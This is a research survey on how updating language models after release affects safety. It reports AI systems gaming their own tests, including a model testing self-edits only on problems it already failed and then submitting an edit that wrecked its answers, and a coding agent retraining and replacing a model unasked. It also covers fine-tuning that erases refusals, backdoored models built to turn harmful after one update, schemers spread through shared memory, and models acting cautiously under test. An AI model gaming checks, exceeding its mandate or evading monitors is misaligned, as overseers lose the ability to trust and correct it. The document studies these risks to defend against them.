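The columns on code and tests describe the sessions in which each model edited its own weights. The 2B model could hardly write working code. The 4B and 9B models could, but they edited their weights by adding random noise. The 4B model's tests repeatedly showed that the edited version solved nothing, but it kept adding edits until the session ended. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any loss of accuracy, and it submitted an edit that destroyed its ability to answer. Only the 27B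 model derived an edit from measurements and dropped it when it did poorly in the tests.

The paper concludes that this ability emerges with scale. The repair results support that conclusion better than the self-editing results do, because all four models attempted the repair under the same token limit and only the largest succeeded. When editing its own weights, the 27B model also gave up under the same limit as the others. It succeeded in a session with a shorter limit, which made each test faster and allowed more of them, but the smaller models were not tested with that limit. Chance could also explain some of the difference, since each size had only one or two sessions per task.

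In all of these sessions, researchers asked for the edit and decided what to do with the result. Fan and colleagues recommend testing every self-edited model for safety as well as performance, then having a person approve it before anyone uses it. A model's operator may not always get to make that decision. In September 2026, the security company Irregular reported in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* that a coding agent had retrained and replaced a model without being told to.

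## How does updating a released model differ from fine-tuning it before release?

Updating a released model can involve the same computation as fine-tuning it before release. A gradient step on the same checkpoint with the same examples produces the same new weights whether the developer takes it before or after release.

Updating a released model differs from fine-tuning it before release in who picks the data, what happens to the model afterwards, and how many models result. The table compares a developer's fine-tuning before release with the most different kind of post-release update, a persistent one in which the model learns automatically from users.

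| | Fine-tuning before release | Automatic learning from users after release |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data | The developer | Users, through what they write, accept and reject |
| What changes the weights last | Usually safety training | The latest update |
| Which model the safety tests describe | The one people use | An ancestor of the one people use |
| Number of versions | One evaluated checkpoint | Up to one per user per update |
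| Whether people can read the change | No, but they can test its effects before release | No, although a saved note could often do the same job readably |
| Where the cause of a harm may lie | In training that ended before release | In that training, in any later update, or in a combination |
| Whether one user's data can affect others | Only through data the developer selects | Yes, if users share the updated weights |

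### Who chooses the training data

A company that fine-tunes a model before release can leave out tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of the behaviour it wants. The 2026 post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that a model that keeps learning after release loses this protection, because it trains on whatever work people give it and is rewarded for doing that work well.

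The post compares this with how jobs change people. Someone who bills by the hour may become less honest about time, and a salesperson may get better at manipulation. It cites the OpenClaw-RL experiment as an early example in AI, because the simulated student's complaints trained the model to hide that an AI had done the homework.

Users can produce harmful training data without malicious intent. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), by Fazl Barez of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. When CodeBot refuses a request, some users reply that they are security professionals and need the answer for their work, and many of them are telling the truth. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, CodeBot gradually learns to comply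 with such requests.

Suppose that of 100 users who push back when CodeBot refuses a request, 95 have a good reason and five are planning an attack. All 100 are happier if CodeBot gives in, and the attackers' victims don't rate the answer, so the feedback always favours giving in. A developer who built a training set from the same conversations would at least have a chance to find the five attackers and mark refusal as the right response to them.

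Developers don't fully control what a model learns either. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, mention a model that talked about goblins more often after training rewarded it for a "nerdy" personality. Before release, though, a developer can look for such side effects and retrain the model while nobody depends on it. Some post-release methods also leave a responsible person to choose the data, such as which fact to edit or which document to turn into a cartridge.

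### Safety training loses the last word

Developers do most safety training late so that it can override behavior the model learned earlier. If the weights are frozen at release, no later training changes them. The post on safety and alignment calls this the "last-mover advantage" and argues that updating the weights while the model is in use removes it.

According to Oxford AIGI, the order of training matters because the same weights hold a model's knowledge and its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Catastrophic forgetting can therefore affect safety training as well as facts and skills, and fine-tuning experiments have found such losses.

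An operator could repeat the safety training after every update. In the keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan (2026) objects that post-training with reinforcement learning is too large and expensive to do repeatedly. This is a strong objection to repeating the whole procedure, but a smaller amount of training may be practical. The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a little character training, which teaches a model how to behave, before each day's new checkpoint is deployed. This would suit a shared model such as Cursor's Composer better than thousands of personal adapters, each of which would need its own training. The post does not test how much training would be enough.

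Safety training could also stop working without the model forgetting it. Samuel Knoche argues in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that training attaches a behaviour to the model's concepts as they are at the time. If later learning changes what the model counts as harm or deception, the same trained behaviour may produce different answers. For example, a coding assistant might still refuse to help with a break-in but, after months of security work, treat a request for attack code as routine testing. The argument is conceptual, and Knoche gives no experiment that shows this happening.

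Data filtering is also less effective when a model keeps learning after release. Some developers remove dangerous material, such as details about weapons, from the pre-training text. A frozen model can still read such material in a prompt, but only a limited amount, and it stores none of it in its weights. A model whose weights are still being updated could gradually learn the removed material.

Filtering the new data is also harder. A company that offers fine-tuning can check a customer's whole dataset before training begins, but an attacker who teaches a model through conversation can supply the material one harmless-looking piece at a time. The post compares models that can be taught this way to models with downloadable weights, which anyone can already retrain on whatever the developer removed.

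*Perspectives on continual learning*, from the same series, surveys AI safety researchers and includes several replies to this argument. One respondent notes that filtering already matters less for agents that can search the web. Two others expect filtering to remain useful because early training shapes a model's concepts and tendencies. Another suggests filtering the data as the model learns from it, though this could be complicated. All respondents who answered the question agreed that learning during deployment would give attackers more opportunities to retrain a model for harmful purposes.

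### Could a model's goals change after release?

The post's most speculative argument concerns goals, the outcomes that a model's behaviour consistently favours. An agent on a long task has to question its subgoals, because some turn out not to be worth pursuing. According to the post, this habit will probably sometimes extend to broader goals. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these conflict, and may respond by ranking one above the others. It may also face situations where people have no clear preferences for it to follow. Developers sometimes encourage reflection too. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, expresses the hope that Claude will endorse its values after careful thought.

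A change in an agent's picture of the world could have the same effect. The post draws an analogy to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity. He then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about other people's.

Such reflection may result in value systematization, in which several values become special cases of one simpler value. A person who moves from common-sense morality to utilitarianism has done this. The new value may lead to conclusions most people welcome, such as more concern for animals, or to ones almost everyone would find appalling.

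A model with frozen weights loses the conclusions it reached in a conversation when that conversation ends. If an update writes them into the weights, or the system saves them as text, later conversations start with them. This is the strongest step in the argument because it applies to anything a model works out for itself, good or bad.

The earlier steps are much less certain. An agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and thorough character training might keep its goals stable even if it does ask. In the survey, eight of nine respondents expected that agents that keep learning would reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this reflection to significantly change the goals of early, highly capable agents. The sample is so small that it shows only that these researchers disagree. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*,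 another post in the series, proposes an experiment that could help. Researchers would train a model to have two goals in different contexts, then put it in a situation where both apply.

### Tests that describe an earlier model

Before CodeBot's release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes and writes secure code by default. If its weights then stayed frozen, those findings would apply until the next version, but CodeBot keeps learning for six months. It learns from security researchers who discuss attacks for legitimate reasons, which makes it more capable of helping an attacker. Its refusals weaken as users push back. It may also learn to behave more cautiously when a prompt resembles a safety test, in which case repeating the tests would not reveal these changes.

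In this hypothetical case, the evaluators' report still accurately describes the checkpoint they tested, but nobody uses that checkpoint any more.

Liu and colleagues note that benchmark results, integration tests, reviews by red teams (testers who try to provoke failures) and, increasingly, formal approval from outside the company all depend on a model's exact weights. Changing the weights after release may therefore invalidate them. The researchers call this "loss of certification" and consider it a more serious drawback of learning in service than the computing time.

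An update can also leave the safety tools that run alongside a model out of date. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) studies small classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of a harmful request or deception. Developers train these monitors on the base model's activations, and a later update may change those activations without changing the monitor.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's answers before an update cannot guarantee its behaviour afterwards, however thoroughly the original is tested. However, the ordinary models in its experiments stayed stable after one harmless training step, and the paper does not claim that this kind of hidden fragility arises naturally.

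The evaluators could test the model again after every update, but Chan argues that this is difficult. Current tests cost too much to run continually, and a model that learns from all its conversations would also learn from the tests. It could then get better at passing them without becoming safer.

Testers can prevent a model from learning directly from the tests by running them on a frozen copy. But if the operator keeps only the updates that score well, selection can still favour models that suit the tests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore recommends judging each new version with evaluations separate from the scores used to select it.

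Months of experience are also hard to imitate in a laboratory. Automated tools can put a model through thousands of invented situations, but each normally starts without a history. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that developers could write an artificial memory as large as a real one but would struggle to reproduce how each event in a real history leads to the next. This difficulty applies to long text memories as much as to weights.

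### From one version to 300,000

Suppose a service trains an adapter for each of 10,000 people every night. After 30 nights it has produced 300,000 versions, all from one evaluated checkpoint. Only 10,000 are in use on any day, but the service replaces them all every night. If the safety tests took an hour per version on one machine, testing each night's adapters within a day would require 417 machines running around the clock.

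Chan argues that how serious the problem is depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. In one of her scenarios, each Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, for a total of 720,000 versions a day. In another, half the world's adults have an assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing after every step would be ideal but is infeasible when a general-purpose model adapts often and separately for each user. Testing a sample of the versions would work if they all developed in similar ways. But small differences in what users write might make the versions increasingly different over time. The versions might also settle into several distinct patterns of behaviour, and a sample could miss a rare, dangerous one. Pacchiardi and colleagues present both as possibilities that researchers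 still have to investigate in real systems.

Updating one shared model keeps the number of versions small enough to test each one. Composer's five-hour cycle, for example, allows about five versions a day. Cursor also reports that the training signal from live use is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress, which is another reason to pool users' data.

Customers already create many versions of released models by fine-tuning them, so automatic updating differs from releasing a single checkpoint partly in degree. However, a customer chooses to fine-tune a model and can test the result before using it. With automatic updates, nobody decides on each version separately, and it becomes unclear when a model should get a new name. Oxford AIGI asks whether a model is a new version after a million conversations, or after ten million.

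### Saved text and the causes of harm

It is easier to delete one learned item from stored text than from a model's weights. Oxford AIGI considers this important for safety because the item may be harmful. An operator can undo a weight change by unloading an adapter or returning to an earlier checkpoint, but this may also remove useful learning.

For this reason, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends storing as much as possible in natural language. In its recommended design, an agent has to take a visible action to save a memory, and people can read, edit or delete what it saved. A filter can then check what the agent saved, which may be only a small part of what it read. The post says some learning will fit more efficiently in weights, and suggests using text for the updates that matter most to safety.

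Text memory can still change behaviour a good deal. A saved note that a user is a security professional and dislikes refusals could have much the same effect on CodeBot as the weight updates described above. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* therefore recommends testing the complete system, including its memory, workflows and rules for using tools, even if the weights have not changed. Text memory is easier to inspect and correct than weights, but people still have to review it, and one survey respondent warned that there might be too much text for them to review and that its meaning might not be clear to them.

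Updating a model after release also makes its failures harder to investigate. Suppose CodeBot helps someone write working malware in its sixth month. If its weights were frozen, investigators could put the same request to the same model. If it had kept learning, they would need the weights from that day, and would have to work out whether the original training, the later learning or both were the cause. If the operator hadn't kept those weights and a record of the updates, investigators might never find out, which would make liability harder to assign.

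### Changes that spread between copies

Dennis and colleagues' overnight pipeline extracted a false lesson about a Python function. That lesson would affect one programmer if it stayed in a personal adapter, but it could affect everyone who uses the model if it were in shared weights.

The post on safety and alignment describes the spread of values, which it calls memetic spread, as a greater concern. Current models can influence one another only indirectly. For instance, some chatbot personas have encouraged users to post text online that helps other people bring up the same persona. Shared weight updates or a shared memory would let models influence one another directly. Coding agents that read and write the same instruction file already have a simple form of shared memory.

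In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that changes to long-term memory could turn an AI that at first behaves as intended into a consistent schemer that hides its aims from its developers. According to the post on safety and alignment, Mallen reasons that values favouring long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because a copy that holds them has a reason to pass them on. Even if rare at first, such values could become common among copies that learn from one another.

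A reply to *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, argues that text memories are less worrying because they will likely put milder pressure on a model's values than reinforcement learning does. If the original training did not produce a desire for power, adding memories later probably won't either. The reply adds that this reasoning is weaker if the developer worked hard to prevent scheming during training but did nothing about it afterwards. The argument also barely covers weight updates that use reinforcement learning on live data, where the pressure might be just as strong as before release.

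Separate adapters would stop changes from spreading through the weights, but developers would again have to test thousands of versions. A shared model is easier to test, but any mistake the tests miss affects every user. One weakness of text memories is that an agent can copy a file much more easily than a set of weights.

### The case for continual updating

Keeping a model frozen also has disadvantages. A CodeBot trained in January has no information about a software library released in March, and it may repeat a mistake in a company's code no matter how often the programmers correct it.

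*Position*, the paper in favour of continual learning while a system is in use, describes four ways conditions change. A system's own actions can alter its surroundings, as when a recommendation service changes its users' tastes. Outside conditions can shift with the seasons or the market. The people in charge may change their goals. And the system will encounter situations its training did not include.

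The paper uses a simulated pendulum with a rusting joint to test how changing conditions affect a learning program. The program has to swing a rod upright and keep it there while friction in the joint grows. The experiment ran for 250,000 steps, and every 30,000 steps the researchers froze a copy of the program and compared it with the original, which kept learning. The later frozen copies did as well as the original on an ordinary pendulum, but on the rusting one they got worse because they had not learned to push hard enough, while the original adapted. The result was similar across 30 runs.

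The paper's commercial example is a system that the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced in 2021 to match drivers with passengers. Each assignment moves a driver, which changes the options for the next passenger. The system kept learning from completed rides. It brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue and shortened waiting times. Before the worldwide launch, Lyft checked the system's safety and performance by repeatedly switching between the old and new systems in live service.

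These examples make a good case for learning where success can be measured reliably. The pendulum's reward measures how upright and steady the rod is, which is exactly what the designers want. A chatbot user's satisfaction is a much poorer measure of whether the chatbot should have refused a request. *Position* limits its argument to systems with feedback that their operators can trust. Language models have such feedback for some tasks, like writing code that must pass a test, but often lack it for safety.

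Continued learning could also repair faults. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that a developer who sees a model misbehave in a new situation could quickly retrain it, which may work better than adding another instruction to its prompt. One survey respondent likewise expected minor faults to become easier to fix. But according to the post, a method that teaches new skills well will not necessarily correct behaviour well.

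Chan raises the possibility that solving continual learning in the right way would remove much of the safety problem. The philosopher W. V. Quine described beliefs as a web in which experience easily changes those at the edge but rarely those at the centre, such as the rules of logic. A model that learned like this could update its knowledge of software libraries without changing its basic values. Chan presents this as a direction for research and asks how developers would ensure that the right values were at the centre.

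### Which differences apply to each method

Only a few methods differ from fine-tuning before release in all the ways listed in the first table. The next table compares the families of methods by their data, their test coverage and the number of versions they produce.

| Method | Who chooses the data | What the original safety tests still cover | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's ordinary new version | Developer | Nothing directly, but the developer tests again | One per release |
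| Customer fine-tuning | Customer | The base model without the adapter | One per training run |
| Cartridges | Whoever picks the document | The base model without the cartridge | One per document, plus combinations |
| Generated adapters | User who supplies the text | The generator, if testers tried it on sample texts | One per text, usually temporary |
| Titans and other memories that update during reading | User, through the text | The starting weights and the update rule | One per session, temporary |
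| Per-user memory tables | User, through the text | The base model and the writer network | One per user, changing constantly |
| Knowledge edits | Whoever holds the weights | The unedited model | One per edit or batch |
| Live training of a shared model | Users, through their reactions | An earlier checkpoint | Several a day for Composer |
| Overnight personal adapters | User, through conversations | The base model without the adapter | One per user per night |
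| Self-directed updates | The model, within limits people set | The model before the edit | One per accepted edit |

Session-bound methods avoid most of the long-term problems because each reset restores the safety-trained weights. Errors and changed values therefore do not build up from one session to the next, and cannot spread to other users through the weights.

Problems can still arise within a session. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that long conversations can already weaken refusals in models with frozen weights, and a memory that learns from the text gives a hostile user something else to manipulate. Developers can test for this before release, but if an operator later saves the memory between sessions, the updates persist, and tests that assumed a reset no longer cover the system in use.

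## Does an update after release weaken safety training?

In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can accidentally undo part of a model's safety training. Their paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, reported that a few examples written to cause damage could make a model comply with harmful requests. Ordinary instruction data with nothing harmful in it also weakened safety training, but less. The size of the loss matters more after release because often no later safety training repairs it.

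### A hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. Training took only 25 gradient steps (five passes through the examples in batches of 20). On a benchmark of harmful requests, the share that the model carried out rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, as judged by another language model.

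The researchers repeated the test on two copies that had received extra safety training, one on 256 examples and one on 10,000. They also compared training all the weights with training a LoRA adapter. The table shows harmful compliance in each case.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
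| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

Extra safety training gave a perfect score before the update but little protection after it. The LoRA columns are the most relevant to updates after release, because customers and personal assistants usually train adapters. Training a small adapter did little damage with 100 examples but a lot with 5,000. Dennis and colleagues' automatic overnight pipeline writes 20 conversations about each piece of information it extracts, so it would reach 5,000 after only 250 pieces.

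Training all the weights also hurt the model's general knowledge. Its MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 25 steps, compared with 68.2% after LoRA training on the same 100 examples. Refusals declined far more than knowledge did, but the lower MMLU score shows that the training damaged more than the model's safety behavior.

One explanation for the loss is that some harmless examples change the weights in the same way harmful examples would. Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of openly harmful data, then training on the 100 least similar. In the copy with 256 extra safety examples, this selection reduced harmful compliance, but only to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random examples. In another setting, which used a different ranking method and the copy with 10,000 extra examples, the selected examples led to more harmful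 compliance than random ones, at 70.6% against 63.4%.

### What happens to the refusals

Guo and colleagues argue that a model that stops refusing after an update has retained its information about what is harmful, rather than lost it, but no longer acts on it. They used the logit lens, which decodes each layer's activations into words. In the updated model, the score for words that begin a refusal still rose through the later layers, but the score for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and went higher.

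They also replaced the updated model's final-layer activations with those from the model before the update, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence about where the damage lay than it sounds, because the final layer's activations determine the next word almost by themselves. The swap would have much the same effect wherever in the network the damage was.

Better evidence comes from how easily refusals return. After training on 100 harmless examples raised a model's compliance with harmful requests, training on ten examples of refusals brought it back to zero. Ten examples are too few to teach a model what counts as harmful, so most of that knowledge must have survived the update.

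### How training can drift into the weights that matter

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical account of why training on an unrelated task would disturb refusals at all. Let θ* be the weights after safety training and Δθ the change that a later update makes. The argument assumes that safety training has left the refusals as good as they can be. A small change then cannot improve them, and the damage depends on the square of the change:

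Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ*F*Δθ

The Fisher information matrix, *F*, measures how strongly the model's answers to harmful requests change when the weights move in each direction. A few directions account for most of *F*, so the answers barely change unless the weights move along those directions.

If a model has *n* weights and *d* sensitive directions, an average of *d*/*n* of a random update's squared length lies along those directions. With three billion weights and ten sensitive directions, that is one part in 300 million, which seems reassuring at first.

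Training does not move in a random direction, however, and it does not move in a straight line. With very small steps, the weights after training for a time *t* are

θ(*t*) − θ* = −*tg* + ½*t*²*Hg* + …

where *g* is the gradient of the new task's loss at the start and *H* is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Even if *g* avoids the sensitive directions completely, *Hg* may not. The distance moved along them then grows with *t*². Damage grows with the square of that distance, and therefore with *t*⁴.

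A model with two weights, *x* and *y*, shows how damage to refusals can speed up during training. Suppose refusals depend only on *y*, with damage 50*y*², and the new task's loss is −*x* − 0.2*xy*. Both weights start at zero, where the gradient points entirely along *x*, so a check of the first step would find no damage. But as *x* grows, raising *y* also lowers the loss. After one unit of training time, *y* is about 0.1 and the damage is 0.5. After two units, *y* is about 0.4 and the damage is about 8, sixteen times as much. Refusals in a real model could similarly hold for a while and then fail quickly.

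The paper calls this decline "structurally inevitable", but its proof supports only a weaker claim. The theorem applies only if *Hg* points partly along the sensitive directions, and the researchers did not measure this in a language model because the calculation requires too much computing power. The theorem also describes only the early part of training.

Their experiments support narrower claims. In the models they examined, a few directions dominated *F*. They also scored each finished update by how far it lay along those directions. When they trained all the weights, the most damaging datasets mostly produced the updates with the highest scores. The score missed one damaging dataset, and it did not work for LoRA.

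Not every update made a model's answers more harmful. The researchers rated answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. A three-billion-parameter Llama scored 1.11 before LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems and 1.10 afterward.

Springer and colleagues describe safety training as leaving a model in a sharply curved region, where small changes to the weights do a lot of harm. Guo and colleagues measured the opposite in their experiments, where safety training reduced the largest values of *F* about a hundredfold in most layers and harmless fine-tuning then raised them again in the final layers. Their method may explain some of the disagreement, because they computed *F* from gradients on refusals, and those gradients shrink as a model becomes more certain of refusing. Both groups conclude that refusals depend on a few directions, and that an update that avoids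 those directions at the start can still do damage.

### How much of the loss comes from poor settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that changing the step size makes a large difference to how much safety is lost, which suggests that the loss is not inevitable. They fine-tuned three models on Dolly, another public set of harmless instructions, first with common settings and then with the best settings they could find. They varied the step size, the number of examples in a batch, the number of batches per step and the number of passes through the data. The table shows harmful compliance on plainly worded requests and on requests disguised to get past a model's refusals.

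| Model | Plain requests, common settings | Plain requests, best settings | Disguised requests, common settings | Disguised requests, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 16.0% | 4.6% | 57.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 83.1% | 66.7% |
| Phi-3, 3B | 49.0% | 18.3% | 80.0% | 65.7% |

Llama still learned under the better settings. It scored 4.9 on a ten-point test of following instructions, compared with 4.5 under the common settings. However, all three models did five to nine points worse on complex but harmless prompts.

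The choice of data also mattered. Llama complied with 16% to 18% of plain harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca, but with at most 0.2% after fine-tuning on samples from a third dataset, ORCA. Kim and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared at a level that barely affected the model's other abilities. Changes to the weights seem to disrupt safety training more easily than general skills, which would explain why large, unsteady training steps damage it first.

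Given these results, the jump from 6.2% to 75.4% is probably closer to a worst case than to what a careful operator would see. Guo and colleagues used a step size that Kim and colleagues describe as high, and the drop in general knowledge also suggests harsh training.

Even with carefully chosen training settings, models still complied with a substantial share of harmful requests, especially disguised ones. Kim and colleagues found those settings by trying many combinations and testing each for safety. A service that trains thousands of personal adapters would need one set of settings that works for data nobody has looked at.

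### Narrow training with broad effects

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported that training a model on bad data for one narrow task can make it behave badly on many others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In one example, Springer and colleagues trained an adapter for the three-billion-parameter Llama on risky financial advice, then tested the model on 520 harmful requests of many kinds. Its harmfulness score rose from 1.11 to 4.71, close to the 4.89 it reached after training on openly harmful answers. Training on bad medical advice raised the score to 2.46. They call these datasets "seemingly benign", but a reader who checked the advice would find it bad.

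*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) explains the spread through features in the model's activations that correspond to kinds of character. Training on bad advice strengthens the features of a careless or malicious character, which then affect answers on other subjects. Springer and colleagues add a newer explanation, that an update on bad advice moves the model's weights along many of the same sensitive directions as an update on openly harmful data.

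The two explanations are compatible, because a change in the weights has to act through the activations. The geometric explanation has less support, since it rests on a comparison of seven datasets and its score did not work for LoRA, the method with which training on financial advice did the most harm.

When a model learns from its users, their feedback could reward a narrow bad habit, such as hiding that an AI helped with homework. An operator who then tested only the model's homework answers would miss any wider change in its behavior.

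### Why tests before an update cannot settle the question

Bakman and colleagues prove that questioning a model before an update and checking its answers, however thoroughly, is not enough to identify one whose refusals will survive the update.

The paper's theorem starts with a set of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a prompt and an answer that the model must not give to it. The paper calls a model aligned if it gives none of these answers, and robustly aligned for some update data if it still gives none of them after one gradient step of any size on that data. The theorem states that, under mild technical conditions, for any forbidden pairs and any update data, being aligned does not imply being robustly aligned. No test based only on inputs and outputs can distinguish a robustly aligned model from one that is only aligned, even with unlimited questions.

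This follows because different weights can compute the same function and still respond differently to training. For example, a tiny model whose output is *w*₂*w*₁*x* could have *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 1, or *w*₁ = 10 and *w*₂ = 0.1. Both versions return *x* for every input, so we can't tell them apart by their outputs. Suppose we train each version for one step on a single example, in which the input 1 should give 2. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, the first version's weights both become 1.1, and its output for the input 1 rises to 1.21. The second version's weights become 10.01 and 1.1, and its output rises to 11.0.

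In a real network the two numbers are matrices, *W*₁ and *W*₂. Replacing them with *AW*₁ and *W*₂*A*⁻¹ leaves every output the same for any invertible matrix *A*. A large *A* has enough free numbers for someone to make the next update produce a particular forbidden answer. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers someone can hide in a model this way may grow in proportion to its spare parameters.

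Bakman and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter Llama and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral to behave well at first but badly after one gradient step on 32 harmless examples. Before that step, these fragile models refused harmful requests and answered trivia questions about as well as ordinary models, and they withheld facts they were supposed to have forgotten about fictional authors. After the step, they complied with many harmful requests, gave mostly wrong answers to the trivia questions and revealed the facts.

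Ordinary models barely changed after the same step, so the experiments are no evidence that normal training produces fragile ones. Even the fragile models mostly stayed well behaved when the step used mathematics problems instead of general instructions. Someone who downloads a model from an unknown source and plans to train it further cannot rule out a hidden change by talking to it, but anyone with the weights can make a trial update and test the result.

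### Adapters and cartridges

Most of the experiments so far use ordinary fine-tuning, which is also how customers train adapters, so the evidence applies directly to those adapters. Kim and colleagues agree with Guo and colleagues that LoRA does less damage than training all the weights. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 complied with 3.7% of plain harmful requests after LoRA, compared with 16.0% after full fine-tuning with common settings.

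A cartridge leaves every weight of the model frozen, but this does not guarantee that the model's safety training stays effective. *ReasonCACHE* (2026), a study of trained prefixes, explains why. The values in such a prefix can point in any direction, and they contribute to the output of each attention layer. That output feeds the next layer, so the deeper layers work on activations that the prefix has already altered.

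*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took the KV cache of a pre-trained model and used it in the instruction-trained version of the same model. Most of the models they tested became more harmful, although the instruction-trained weights were unchanged. The reused values had more effect than the reused keys.

A cartridge is a milder intervention. It sits beside the cache of the user's question rather than replacing it, and Self-Study trains it to imitate the safety-trained model's answers. But that training covers only the document, and Laguna and colleagues found that models with cartridges seldom decline questions they cannot answer. Declining such questions is different from refusing harmful requests, but the finding is a good reason to check whether cartridges affect those refusals too. No direct test of this appears to exist.

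### Learning steps within a session

In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested whether a few learning steps during use can weaken refusals. In their simplest experiment, the model takes one to ten gradient steps to predict the user's question better, answers with the new weights, and then discards them. The question is the only training data, so the model sees no examples of how to comply. The researchers drew ten answers to each of 50 harmful requests and counted a failure if any of the ten was harmful. With LoRA updates, the average failure rate across models rose from 4% to 17%.

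Safety training weakened less in larger models. Training all the weights of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 raised its failure rate from 2% to as much as 24%. With LoRA, the failure rate never exceeded 8% for the 70-billion-parameter version or 2% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. The researchers did not tune the settings separately for the large models, which may make them look safer than they are.

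The figures are also noisy, since each request counts for two percentage points. One Qwen model went from 0% to 16% after one step, then fell to 2% after five. When attackers could supply their own training examples, both large and small models largely stopped refusing. An operator who lets users choose what a model trains on therefore takes a much bigger risk than one who trains only on the prompt.

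Titans and similar designs differ from this set-up because their memories are separate parts that the developer trains to be updated during use. A developer could run safety training with the memory switched on, so that the model learns to refuse harmful requests while its memory is changing.

Methods that retrain existing layers are closer to the experiment. In-Place Test-Time Training updates the last matrix of selected MLPs, and End-to-End Test-Time Training updates MLPs in the last quarter of the network. Guo and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning had its sharpest effect on refusals in the last matrix of MLPs in the final layers. This overlap is a reason to test whether these methods weaken refusals, though it does not show that they do. Testers could give a model a long harmless document and then make harmful requests in the same session.

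### Knowledge edits

Ten edits can change more than ten facts. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) reports on ten ROME edits to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. One language model compared answers from the original and edited versions and proposed differences. Another then tried to use each proposed difference to tell which version had written a new answer.

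The edited model tended to digress into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, which were subjects of some of the edits. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. Its results on a standard benchmark of yes-or-no questions showed almost no change. The differences were modest. Those that passed the test typically distinguished the two versions in 63% to 71% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The original was a pre-trained model without safety training, so the experiment shows a shift in attitudes but doesn't test refusals.

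Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) included safety-trained models in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*. They found that a few dozen edits lowered scores on two safety benchmarks. One tests whether a model recognises toxic statements and the other whether it picks true answers, so neither measures whether it refuses harmful requests. With many editing methods, the scores had improved again by 100 edits, but the researchers suspect this wasn't a real gain because the edits had by then disrupted the model too badly.

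*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) comes closer to a direct test because it counts harmful responses. Editing widened the gap between the number of harmful responses in pseudocode, a rough form of computer code, and the number in ordinary text. Harmful responses increased less in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 than in a seven-billion-parameter one. The result applies to a correction like Brenholt's move to Porto only if the edits in the experiment were equally harmless.

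### Learning from a stream of prompts

*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) studies updates that build up as a model works through many prompts. The model writes many answers to each prompt, and training rewards those that match the most common one, so nobody has to supply the right answer.

The researchers trained five models of up to eight billion parameters on competition mathematics, a narrow skill with definite answers, for 250 steps. They then tested the models on three sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusals. Harmful compliance rose by at most two percentage points, and in one case it fell by 30, so the training did little to weaken the models' refusals.

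Harmful compliance rose in all three tested models once the researchers added 50 harmless instructions to the mathematics. They suggest that rewarding a model for following instructions also makes it more willing to follow harmful ones. If so, the same could happen to an assistant whose users are all well-meaning. Another possible explanation is the scoring method. The software compared answers by their last token, which works for a number but is a poor way to judge a paragraph of advice, so many of the rewards for instructions may have been close to arbitrary.

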